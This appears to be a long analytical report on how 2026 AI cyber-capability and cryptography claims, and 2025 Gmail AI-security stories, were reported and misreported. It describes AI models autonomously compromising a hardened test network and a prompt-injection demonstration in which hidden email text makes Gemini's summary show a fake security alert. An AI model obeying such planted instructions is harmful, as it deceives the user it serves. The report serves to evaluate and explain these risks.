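The official's version is milder than Rudd's, as Warner relayed it, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the model eventually broke in. Saying "Mythos found the flaws but couldn't use them" would go beyond the evidence, as "NSA confirms" did. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The public evidence supports only that Mythos found flaws in classified systems within hours during an authorized test, and that a senator says a general told him it broke into almost all of those systems.

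### A hardened network in December

By the end of the year, AISI had a harder simulated company network, Zero Energy, which it spent five months building with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login for it. They had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research division's Windows computers.

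AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Even allowing for luck, 12 successes in 12 independent runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent under the same conditions. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

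The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the time of the fastest of the 12 runs, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median was 15.4 hours, almost three times as long. The article gives both figures, but someone who read only the headline would take the fastest run for a typical one.

Most of the conditions made the attack easier. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' safeguards were off, so the results don't reflect what members of the public can do with them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, lists several more:

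- The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to its alerts.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked any patches released from September 2026 onward.
- A configuration mistake let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the attack.
- Everything ran on the company's own premises, without the cloud services that most organizations use.

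The last of these makes the network less typical, though not necessarily easier to attack. AISI also noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the models' results, so the test doesn't show the limit of their ability.

The NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, had helped review the network's design before it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The summary line refers to a changed risk for "all organisations." This is too broad as a description of the test, because few organizations have a network like Zero Energy. It is easier to defend as a judgment about where the technology is going, because no model had completed even the weakly defended network before April.

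### What the skeptics got right

The claim that nobody had shown Mythos Preview could beat good defenses was accurate in April, and it remained accurate after the December test because AISI had run only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. The broader claim that AI cannot beat good defenses had no support in April, and by December it was false for a hardened network that nobody was monitoring.

Help Net Security's claim about Mythos Preview may have been true, but it was not justified. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so Mythos Preview would quite possibly have failed too. Even so, a company that read "can't" in April and put off improving its defenses had no good reason to do so, and might have lost eight months of preparation.

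Testers can avoid this error by limiting the claim to what they saw. After testing GPT-6 Astra, the security company Irregular wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that "the capabilities we observed did not extend" to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The same model later got through AISI's hardened network. The results don't conflict, because the targets were different and Irregular had not claimed that the model was incapable of such attacks. A summary saying "GPT-6 Astra can't attack hardened targets" would have been wrong within months.

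The December result is strong evidence for the rating that OpenAI calls "Critical," which a model can reach by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. But the test had no security staff who could notice the intruder and cut it off. How the models would do against such a team is unknown, just as their performance against hardened networks was in April.

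Skeptics were more accurate about what criminals would do with the technology. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeated Anthropic's unverified claims about Mythos as fact, but argued that AI was mainly making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. It called attacks by fully autonomous AI "largely aspirational." In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

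Two months later, the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). This fits the think tank's view of how criminals use AI, but it doesn't fit the idea that the April warnings had been a false alarm, which some readers could have taken from the quiet summer.

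## The encryption rumours and warnings of November and December 2026

The argument over Mythos Preview was about software flaws, which vendors can patch. In November 2026, people began to say that AI had found a weakness in the mathematics that protects internet traffic, which would be much harder to repair. Within three weeks, the public could read that a laboratory might have cracked the world's best-known encryption method, that experts had refuted the rumour, and that three US agencies had confirmed part of it.

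### The HAWK attack of July 2026

Four months earlier, Anthropic had published a cryptographic finding under nearly ideal conditions. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, dated July 28, 2026, describes an attack that the model Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Mythos Preview used about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited.

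For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, making the attack about 67 million (2²⁶) times as fast. Anthropic described this as cutting HAWK's "key strength in half," which some readers will take to mean that the attack is only twice as fast. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and consulted academics. In July it released the paper and demonstration code, and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. Anyone with the skill could run the attack and watch it recover a key. The company's other main result, an attack on a weakened version of AES, required far too much computation to run, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

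Disclosing the weakness openly did little harm in this case because no product used HAWK. Anthropic wrote that researchers should also consider what to do if a model found a weakness with "an immediate real-world impact," and that academia, government and industry would have to help answer that question.

### RSA, elliptic curves and lattices

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to, and the browser has to check that it has really reached the bank. Public-key cryptography does both jobs. It relies on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve.

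RSA relies on the fact that any computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but no publicly known method can recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time if the product is long enough. In RSA-2048, the product has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer starts at a public point on a curve and makes a secret number of jumps. Someone who sees only the start and finish can't feasibly work out that number. The keys are much shorter than RSA keys, and two of the most widely used curves, P-256 and Curve25519, have 256-bit keys.

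A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break both methods. NIST has therefore adopted "post-quantum" standards, which run on ordinary computers but should withstand quantum ones. ML-KEM sets up secret keys and ML-DSA makes signatures. Both rely on lattices, high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard without one, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) explains, following *MIT Technology Review*. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare, usually in combination with an older method.

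### Hints and rumors, November 16 to 29

Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that on November 16 Anthropic privately sent drafts of new results about lattices to outside cryptographers and the US government. The next day, cryptographers held a closed meeting at MIT. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), reports that the AI commentator Andrew Curran noticed the agenda had listed a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, and that someone later changed the session's title to "discussion."

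Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog on November 25 that AI laboratories almost certainly had major news about cryptography. On November 27 he said he had solid information that a laboratory would soon publish a big theoretical result that posed no imminent threat to any existing system. He had also heard countless rumors about other discoveries, some of which would be an imminent threat if true. He took the rumors seriously partly because earlier ones about AI and mathematics had mostly turned out to be right.

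Aaronson had made one confident claim about a harmless result and passed on rumours about dangerous ones. News stories emphasized the danger. According to Otto's summary, *The Guardian* reported on November 28 that the laboratories had findings that might upend the security of the whole internet. The same day, The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) opened with the sentence "Artificial intelligence is no longer a force for good." It then predicted that the "bombshell" revelations "are going to disrupt" a cornerstone of world finance.

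The most specific rumor was that a laboratory had cracked RSA-2048. When someone posted this claim, Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people." A laboratory with such a method could easily have proved it by publishing the two prime factors of a well-known 2,048-bit challenge number, which has been public for more than two decades. Publishing them would not have revealed the method, and anyone with a laptop could have checked them instantly. Nobody published the factors. This doesn't refute the rumor, because a laboratory might have kept quiet, but the only support for the claim was that people repeated it.

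People who knew more gave only hints. A panel of 21 experts called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) first appeared in public on the weekend of November 28 and 29. According to Tangermann, an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement that the group had not yet published. One member, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, wrote that some of the speculation was exaggerated and some was simply wrong, without specifying which. Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, posted that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA. Readers could reasonably infer that an announcement was coming, but not what it would be.

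### The German agency's review

On November 30 Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told Reuters that its cryptography experts were "reviewing the matter intensively" and that it would offer no further assessment until they had finished. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, kept the context that no AI laboratory had made the claim publicly and that cybersecurity experts were skeptical. An AI-generated summary above the article changed the first point to "No AI lab has confirmed the claim," which suggests slightly more strongly that there was something to confirm.

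Tangermann's headline presented this review as a warning. On the same day, Paganini (2026) used the headline *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, which described what the agency did and included the main caveat, that the claim was unproven.

The review was little evidence about RSA, because an agency responsible for computer security would probably look into such a rumor whether or not it was true. The BSI told Reuters that it was following the public debate. Tangermann nevertheless wrote that the announcement had heightened existing fears. The talk prompted an official review, which then made the talk seem better founded, as in the loop between officials and the press that Brito and Watkins described.

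A technical term also made the rumour more frightening. Tangermann, drawing on an explainer in *Nature*, wrote that an AI algorithm might be able to break RSA in "polynomial time," and described this as a sign that a problem is feasibly breakable. The term describes only how the work grows as the key gets longer. Methods that take n³ and n¹⁰⁰ steps for a key of n bits both run in polynomial time, but for a 2,048-bit key the first needs about 8.6 billion steps, which a computer can finish quickly, while the second needs 2¹¹⁰⁰, which no computer will ever finish.

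### The papers of November 30

Late that day Anthropic published four papers with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the reasoning. Three support the security of lattice cryptography, especially a slower kind that uses unstructured lattices. The fourth describes how a quantum computer could attack the structured lattices used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which the review group CIRG published at the same time, describes the new attack as "quasi-polynomial." For a lattice with a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the running time is about n raised to a multiple of log n. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

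An attack can be a great theoretical advance and have no practical use. As an invented example, suppose that the best old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). When n is 256, log₂ n is 8, so the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁸⁰. The new attack is faster only when n exceeds about 6,400, where both take about 2³²⁰⁰ steps.

The real standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components instead. CIRG wrote that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break their weakest versions. The group chose that number, which has 302 digits, to convey the scale, so it is a very low floor and not an estimate. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far from feasible.

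CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether any improvement will threaten the standards. Anthropic wrote that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, although it still ranked both standards among the strongest available. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the older systems. It also advised organizations to combine methods that rely on different mathematics, so that one break doesn't expose everything.

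The assessment covered only lattices, not whether AI laboratories had found new weaknesses in RSA or elliptic curves. Even within lattice research, the group had to distinguish Anthropic's attack from some recent non-quantum attacks that build on a result by OpenAI.

### The dismissals of December 1

Many readers and reporters thought the rumors had been about the four papers. Rhein-Zeitung's *Cybersicherheit* (2026), a German story, said in its headline that the rumors of cracked encryption had been "entkräftet" (refuted), and explained in its summary line that the attack on the new methods would take a "galactic" amount of computing. That is a good reason not to worry about the lattice attack, but it has no bearing on RSA, which most of the rumors concerned.

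Martin's story is more careful and includes the review group's advice and warning that the attack would probably improve. But the headline says the "encryption-breaking" discovery "is not a threat," as if there had been only one discovery, and the text calls the social media claims about RSA "false." "Unsupported" would have been accurate, because by December 1 nobody had published evidence that RSA was broken or evidence that ruled it out.

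The harmless theoretical result Aaronson had predicted arrived, but it made the rumors about other discoveries neither more nor less well founded. He made this point himself on November 30, writing that he had no firm information about an imminent threat, only rumors that he couldn't trace or entirely dismiss. The *Science and Technology Daily* also correctly reported that the papers confirmed part of what Aaronson had written and left open whether more dangerous findings existed.

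On November 30, Anthropic offered the reassurance that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. This was accurate about the lattice papers, but people who had spent a week hearing about RSA could easily be misled by taking it as an answer to the rumors. Anthropic very probably knew of other findings by then, since three US agencies had an assessment of such discoveries ready two days later.

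### Two US texts on December 2

The next day the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use." Their current assessment was that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

The joint statement ruled out only a threat that was both "immediate and widespread." It left open an immediate threat to a few valuable targets, or a threat to everyone in five years. The summary line of *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) shortened the phrase to "no immediate threat," which also rules out the first possibility. British officials used those words the following day, so the shorter version may well be true, but it goes further than the joint statement did.

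On the same day, the NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The notice, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, mentions the companies' discoveries and continues: "This threat, alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing, presents a significant threat."

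The NSA notice and the joint statement don't contradict each other. The notice applies "significant threat" to the discoveries and quantum computers together, and gives no date for the danger. It also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A weakness that nobody can exploit for years therefore matters now to anyone whose secrets must last that long, but much less to someone whose message will be worthless next week. The NSA was writing for the first group and the joint statement was for everyone, so some difference in tone was reasonable.

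Each text, read alone, would still have left a very different impression from the other. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, covered both in one story and reported that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice research. They gave two reasons to doubt that they did: the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

### Stories that merged the two findings

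Other accounts conflated the published lattice papers with the undisclosed discoveries. The two were easy to confuse because they became public two days apart, Anthropic was involved in both, and both came with advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography.

The summary of Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, states that the findings "pose no practical threat today," but that large companies had joined the NSA in urging a fast migration. The "but" makes the migration sound like a response to the lattice findings, which would make little sense because those findings concern the standards that organizations are supposed to migrate to. Otto's summary line on December 2 follows the officials' reassurance with "researchers expect attacks to improve," which probably comes from CIRG's forecast about the lattice attack.

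This distortion could lead people to do the opposite of what the agencies advised. Someone who reads that AI has found an attack on lattices, and then that the NSA has warned about AI discoveries, might conclude that ML-KEM is the weak system and put off adopting it. But the undisclosed discoveries make adopting ML-KEM more urgent, because they affect methods it is meant to replace.

Some coverage named quantum computers as the threat instead of AI. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had issued a statement supporting the government. Paoletto's article, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reported the statement accurately, but its headline mentioned only the quantum threat. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, said quantum computing was already here and gave this as the reason for the NSA's advice. Small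 quantum computers exist, but none can break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. The name "post-quantum" probably encouraged this mistake, and Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, suggested that "post-AI" might be more appropriate.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) overstated the government's warning in its opening sentence and understated the evidence in the line under its headline. The opening sentence said the government had warned that AI models were "getting closer to cracking the encryption that underpins all of modern life." The government had referred to "some cryptography," and had not described how close anyone was to cracking it. The line under the headline said there was "no evidence" that AI had cracked modern encryption. There was no public proof, but an official statement that AI companies had found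 weaknesses in encryption now in use is still evidence, even if of something well short of a practical break.

### NIST's confidence

On December 3, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and that it "remains confident" its post-quantum standards are secure. It urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, starting with their most critical systems.

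In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) points out how little NIST's statement of confidence covers. It appears to refer to the published lattice papers and not to the undisclosed discoveries. NIST named no affected algorithm and didn't indicate whether the problem involved quantum computers. It did announce that it was assessing its older standards and would soon bring forward their retirement dates, which suggests less confidence in them. Someone who sees only the words "NIST remains confident" could apply them to the RSA or elliptic-curve keys on their own server, even though NIST was reconsidering both methods.

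### Guesses about the affected algorithm

No official text named the affected method, so outsiders tried to work out which one it was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." He thought RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might be good enough for now. Tsai (2026) collected this and other reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

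Valsorda bases his conclusion on two observations. The first is that AI companies had made the discoveries. A new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a machine to run it on, and none of the texts mentioned progress on such machines, so he infers that the attack works on ordinary computers. The second is the list of methods that the NSA's guidance tells operators to find and remove. Matishak and Martin say the list includes some methods that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies.

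The first observation is fairly persuasive. The second is weaker because, as Matishak and Martin also report, none of the methods on the list had been approved for national security systems. The NSA could have told operators to remove them even if nobody had found anything new. It might also have listed several sound methods to avoid revealing which one was weak.

The guidance is better evidence about RSA. In it, the NSA suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a possible stopgap where operators can't upgrade yet. The agency would be unlikely to suggest this for its most sensitive networks if it knew of a general method for breaking RSA. A weakness that affects only shorter keys, such as those in RSA-2048, remains possible.

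Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, reported hearing from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256. He added that cryptographers mean something different by "broken" than most people do. For them, an attack that is much cheaper than the designers promised is a break, even if nobody could ever carry it out. A 256-bit curve should take about 2¹²⁸ operations to attack. Imagine a machine that performs a billion billion operations per second:

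| Cost of the attack | Time on this machine | Would a cryptographer call the curve broken? |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ operations | About 11 trillion years | No |
| 2¹⁰⁰ operations | About 40,000 years | Yes |
| 2⁸⁰ operations | About two weeks | Yes |

"P-256 is broken" would be correct in both the second and third rows, but people's data would be in danger only in the third. If a retelling omits Schneier's remark, readers are likely to assume the third row applies.

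Prince had attended a briefing, and his advice was broader: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." This is more cautious than Valsorda's inference but doesn't contradict it, because people can prepare for both methods to fail without knowing that both have. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and described the migration as a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

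The theory about 256-bit curves is still a guess, though it is the best-supported public one. Valsorda, Schneier's source and Prince do not count as three independent witnesses, because Valsorda was reasoning from public documents, Schneier's source may have read Valsorda's post, and Prince did not single out a curve.

### The laboratories' statement of December 5

Anthropic and OpenAI then issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed." They are unrelated to the lattice papers, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public."

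That last point settled whether the government had been warning about the lattice research, but the statement did not establish which method was affected. The companies wrote that the new standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, which fits a problem with elliptic curves, RSA or both.

The companies also announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than in several years. This is better evidence of how serious they thought the weaknesses were than the words they used to describe them, because a rushed migration is expensive and a company that privately considered the weaknesses trivial would have little reason to pay for one. However, both companies had just endorsed the government's call to hurry and would have looked inconsistent if they had kept to their old schedules.

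Two rival companies, three US agencies and British officials now agreed that the weaknesses were real. The governments had learned of them from the companies, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, but the agencies employ people who can check such work. Outsiders still could not check it. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. According to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites, the NSA has since halted their research in this area.

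### The six questions applied to the main texts

| Question | CIRG, November 30 | Joint US statement, December 2 | NSA notice, December 2 | NIST, December 3 | Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system? | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | "Some cryptography currently in use" | "Some cryptographic systems currently in use" | NIST's post-quantum standards | Some internet cryptography, but not the post-quantum standards |
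| Under what conditions? | A huge quantum computer | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| How severe? | Cost far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | Not an "immediate and widespread" threat | A "significant threat" together with quantum computing | Standards still secure | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |
| How certain? | Papers and proofs public; cost estimate preliminary | Agencies' current assessment; no public evidence | No public evidence | NIST's own assessment of the reported research | Separate findings at two companies; no public evidence |
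| Happened or could happen? | Could, in theory | Could; no known attack mentioned | Could; adversaries are already collecting data | Could | Could; no known attack mentioned |
| What should the reader do? | Continue migrating; choose the highest security level practical | Upgrade quickly | List vulnerable systems and migrate now | Migrate faster, critical systems first | Follow the NSA's steps |

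CIRG and NIST were discussing the lattice research, while the other three texts concern the undisclosed weaknesses. A writer who combines the severity in CIRG's column with the system in the joint US statement would report that attacks on the cryptography now in use need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which no source claimed. Combining the system from CIRG with the severity from the NSA leads to the opposite error of reporting a significant threat to ML-KEM.

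The texts agree much more in the last row than in the others. They all recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, so a reader who understood nothing else could still have taken the right step.

### Secrecy and the guesswork it invites

The companies had good reasons for withholding the details. The usual 90-day disclosure deadline suits software flaws, which a vendor can patch. Replacing a method of encryption means changing browsers, servers, bank cards, and devices whose chips can't be updated. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need months, even with large budgets and full knowledge of the problem.

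Naming the affected method would also help attackers with capable AI models of their own. Breaking HAWK took 60 hours and $100,000 of computing once someone had chosen it as a target. Widely used methods have had far more scrutiny and should cost more to attack, but knowing which one to target would still save attackers a lot of wasted effort.

Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the companies announced that RSA was unaffected, they would narrow the list of candidates. If they denied every false rumour, their silence about the next one would amount to confirmation. They could safely deny a connection with the lattice papers because officials had already cleared the post-quantum standards, but they couldn't safely comment on RSA. The public therefore had no authoritative answer to the rumour that had alarmed it most.

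The guesses can themselves do harm. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, an administrator who read about RSA in November and switched a server from RSA to P-256 would have moved from a method that may be sound to one that may be weak. Soghoian also worries that organizations will rush their migrations without enough planning and testing, and take important systems down.

Whether the secrecy is worth these drawbacks depends on how much it still hides. A capable attacker can read Valsorda's analysis and start with 256-bit curves. If the analysis is right, official silence now withholds the answer mainly from administrators who don't follow cryptographers' blogs, but if it is wrong, the silence still protects a great deal. Outsiders can't tell whether it is right, so it is hard to fault the companies for refusing to name the method in the first week.

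The companies' timing is easier to criticize. Before the papers came out, Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack should disclose that it exists, withhold the details and give everyone time to migrate. The companies eventually did something close to this, although they describe no practical attack. But the sentence separating the weaknesses from the lattice papers did not appear until December 5. The NSA's guidance had already left the lattice standards unchanged on December 2, so attackers would have learned almost nothing new if that sentence had been published alongside it. Reporters would also have had the sentence before most of them wrote the stories that conflated the two.

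## What users do after a warning, and whether they believe the next one

Companies and governments had to do most of the work in response to the encryption warnings of late 2026. In two 2025 stories about Gmail, by contrast, reporters told ordinary users that their accounts were in danger and that they should act. Both stories had a factual basis but greatly overstated how many people needed to worry.

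### A demonstration becomes a warning to 1.8 billion people

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can summarize emails. On July 10, 2025, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described how an attacker could abuse this feature with prompt injection, by hiding instructions in an email as invisible text. If the recipient asks for a summary, Gemini follows the instructions and adds a fake security alert, such as a warning that someone has stolen the recipient's password, with a phone number to call.

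A researcher had submitted the demonstration to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI. The program rated the risk moderate, because attackers could send such emails in bulk but still needed each victim to ask for a summary and believe it. TechBriefly (2025) reported that Google was adding defenses and had seen no evidence of real attacks.

Based on the finding, Figueroa advised users not to treat Gemini's summaries as authoritative security alerts. The other recommendations, such as removing hidden text from incoming mail, were for security teams and AI companies.

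SecurityWeek's headline, *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*, gives the product and the trick but no number of users. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) advised readers to double-check unusual instructions in summaries.

Other outlets measured the danger by the total number of Gmail users, as in GB News' *Warning issued to all 1.8 billion Gmail users over new AI-powered scams*. Gizchina's *Google Gemini Exploited* (2025) reported that attackers "are embedding hidden commands within emails," presenting a proof of concept as an attack already under way. The Kashmir Monitor's *Google Warns 1.8 Billion Gmail Users of Stealth Password Theft Threat* repeated that error and also wrongly reported that Google itself had issued "a critical warning."

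Only people who ask Gemini to summarize their email can fall for this attack. If 5 percent of Gmail users asked for these summaries, 90 million people would be exposed, but far fewer would receive a malicious email and act on it.

The story appeared again in August. DigiBangla Tech News' *Indirect Prompt Injection Emerges as New Cyber Risk* (2025), following *Men's Journal*, reported that Google had issued "a major warning to its 1.8 billion Gmail users," and cited Google's blog. The source was probably a June post in which Google (2025) described filters it was building against hidden instructions. If so, the coverage turned an announcement of defenses into a warning about a new danger.

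The advice reached the public more accurately than the facts did. Gizchina told readers never to trust security alerts in Gemini summaries, which the finding supported. It also suggested setting email programs to block or mark hidden text, a task Figueroa had given to security teams and few people could manage at home. But someone who believed the whole exaggerated story and followed its main advice would have been safe from the attack.

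### The emergency warning that Google never issued

The second story began in June 2025, when attackers stole data from a Google database that ran on Salesforce software. According to TheTechHacker, a minor technology site, the database held business contact details, and the attackers did not reach consumers' mailboxes or passwords. On August 26 the security company Trend Micro published *Google Data Breach Exposes 2.5 Billion Gmail Users to New Scam Risks* (2025). Other outlets reported that Google had sent all 2.5 billion users an emergency warning. *Forbes*, quoted in BetaNews' *Google hits out at ‘entirely false’ claims*, called that story "completely misleading."

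It isn't clear how news of the theft became a warning. Android Authority's *Google debunks claims of major Gmail security alert* (2025) blames outlets that presented data about phishing as a mass alert. HotHardware's *Correction* (2025) suggests that the reports came from a Google post about thefts from Salesforce customers. Both explanations could be right. The supposed number of Gmail users had also grown by 700 million since the July stories, and neither number measured how many people were at risk.

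On September 1, Google denied the story in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), which says claims of "a broad warning to all Gmail users" are "entirely false." Malwarebytes' *No we didn’t warn all Gmail users about imminent digital doom* (2025) pointed out that Google didn't identify the claims it was denying, presumably to avoid spreading them. Google also didn't mention the Salesforce theft.

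Google had denied issuing a warning, but the headline of Engadget's *Google says reports of a major Gmail security issue are 'entirely false'* extends the denial to the security issue itself. As far as anyone has shown, Gmail had not been broken into, though a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that nobody had stolen anything from Google. Google's reassurance that it blocks more than 99.9 percent of phishing and malware also means that up to 1,000 of every million malicious messages could still arrive.

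Some outlets corrected their stories. Trend Micro revised its text on September 3 and added a note, but left the 2.5 billion figure in the headline. HotHardware put "Correction" in its headline, but wrote in the new text that Google's denial "turned out to be completely false," when it evidently meant that the earlier reports were false.

The image at the top of HotHardware's page is still labeled "gmail change password asap hackers." If the thieves took only business contact details, changing a Gmail password doesn't address the theft. The finding supported a narrower warning, mainly for the businesses in the database, about calls and emails from people posing as Google. Google recommended learning to recognize phishing and using passkeys, which replace a password with a key stored on the user's device. This is sound general advice but has little to do with the database.

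If needless advice leads 1 percent of 2.5 billion people to spend five minutes each changing a password, they lose about 2 million hours in total. The false story could also help criminals, because someone who has read that Google is urging everyone to change their password has a reason to believe a fake email that says the same. The attack in the Gemini demonstration depended on that kind of message.

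### How people hear about security

Few people learn about security from researchers or courses. *Breaking! A Typology of Security and Privacy News and How It's Shared* (2018) reports on a survey of 1,999 people, conducted over two years, about events then in the news. People shared news of financial data breaches most often (42 percent) and politically motivated attacks least often (21 percent). Older people were less likely to hear such news in conversation.

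In a related online survey, 852 people reported what had led to their most recent security precautions, 1,947 in all. The most common trigger was social, meaning they had talked to other people or seen what others did. Those who reported a social trigger were four times as likely to tell others about the change. A friend's retelling of a Gmail story may therefore matter more than the article.

The sources also cover different things. In *Identifying Patterns in Informal Sources of Security Information*, Rader and Wash used software that sorts texts by topic to compare 301 stories told by students, 1,072 newspaper articles and 509 advice pages, all from 2011 and 2012. The students' stories were mostly about who attacks people, the advice pages about how attacks work, and the newspapers about what attacks lead to. Phishing and viruses were common in the stories and on the advice pages but had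 almost disappeared from the newspapers, presumably because they were no longer news. Someone who relied on newspapers would have read a lot about huge breaches and little about the tricks most likely to reach their own inbox. The Gemini stories of 2025 were better in this respect, since even the exaggerated ones explained how the trick worked.

*The efficacy potential of cyber security advice as presented in news articles* (Quinlan, Ceross and Simpson, 2023) found that the amount of advice in the news had risen sharply since 2018, but that the articles were often short and hard to read, so people may not be able to use the advice.

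The quantity of advice is also a problem. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, collected 1,264 documents about online security. A third (421) contained no advice a reader could act on, and 229 were advertisements. The rest contained 374 different pieces of advice for ordinary users, which the researchers then had 1,586 members of the public and 41 security professionals rate.

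The professionals considered 89 percent of the advice effective, but they also placed 118 pieces of it among the "top 5" things a user should do. Disagreement between experts can't explain so many. Three professionals rated each piece, so if each had kept to a fixed list of five and rated a random selection, they would have given only about 15 such ratings in total. They must have given the top rating far too freely. Members of the public did much the same, putting 146 pieces in their top three, and their priorities had little or no relation to the professionals'.

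The professionals also tended to think it was harmful not to change passwords, although NIST at the time advised against changing them routinely. So reporters who told Gmail users to change their passwords after a theft that involved no passwords were following a habit that many experts shared.

### Intentions and measured behavior

Surveys record what people remember or intend, which may differ from what they do. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *What breach?*, avoided this problem by studying the browsing histories of 303 people who let researchers monitor their home computers. They searched the histories for pages about six major security incidents between 2014 and 2017, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the theft of almost 150 million people's data from the credit agency Equifax.

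Only 16 percent of the participants opened a page about any of the six incidents. Of the 59 people who very probably had an Equifax credit report, and so very probably had their data stolen, 15 read about the breach.

These figures leave out browsing on phones and other computers. A follow-up survey suggested that the histories covered about 57 percent of participants' browsing. If the rest was similar, the true share of readers was at most about 28 percent (0.16 / 0.57). The figures also miss anyone who heard the news on television or saw a headline without clicking, so they are good evidence that few people look for details, but not that few people know an incident has happened.

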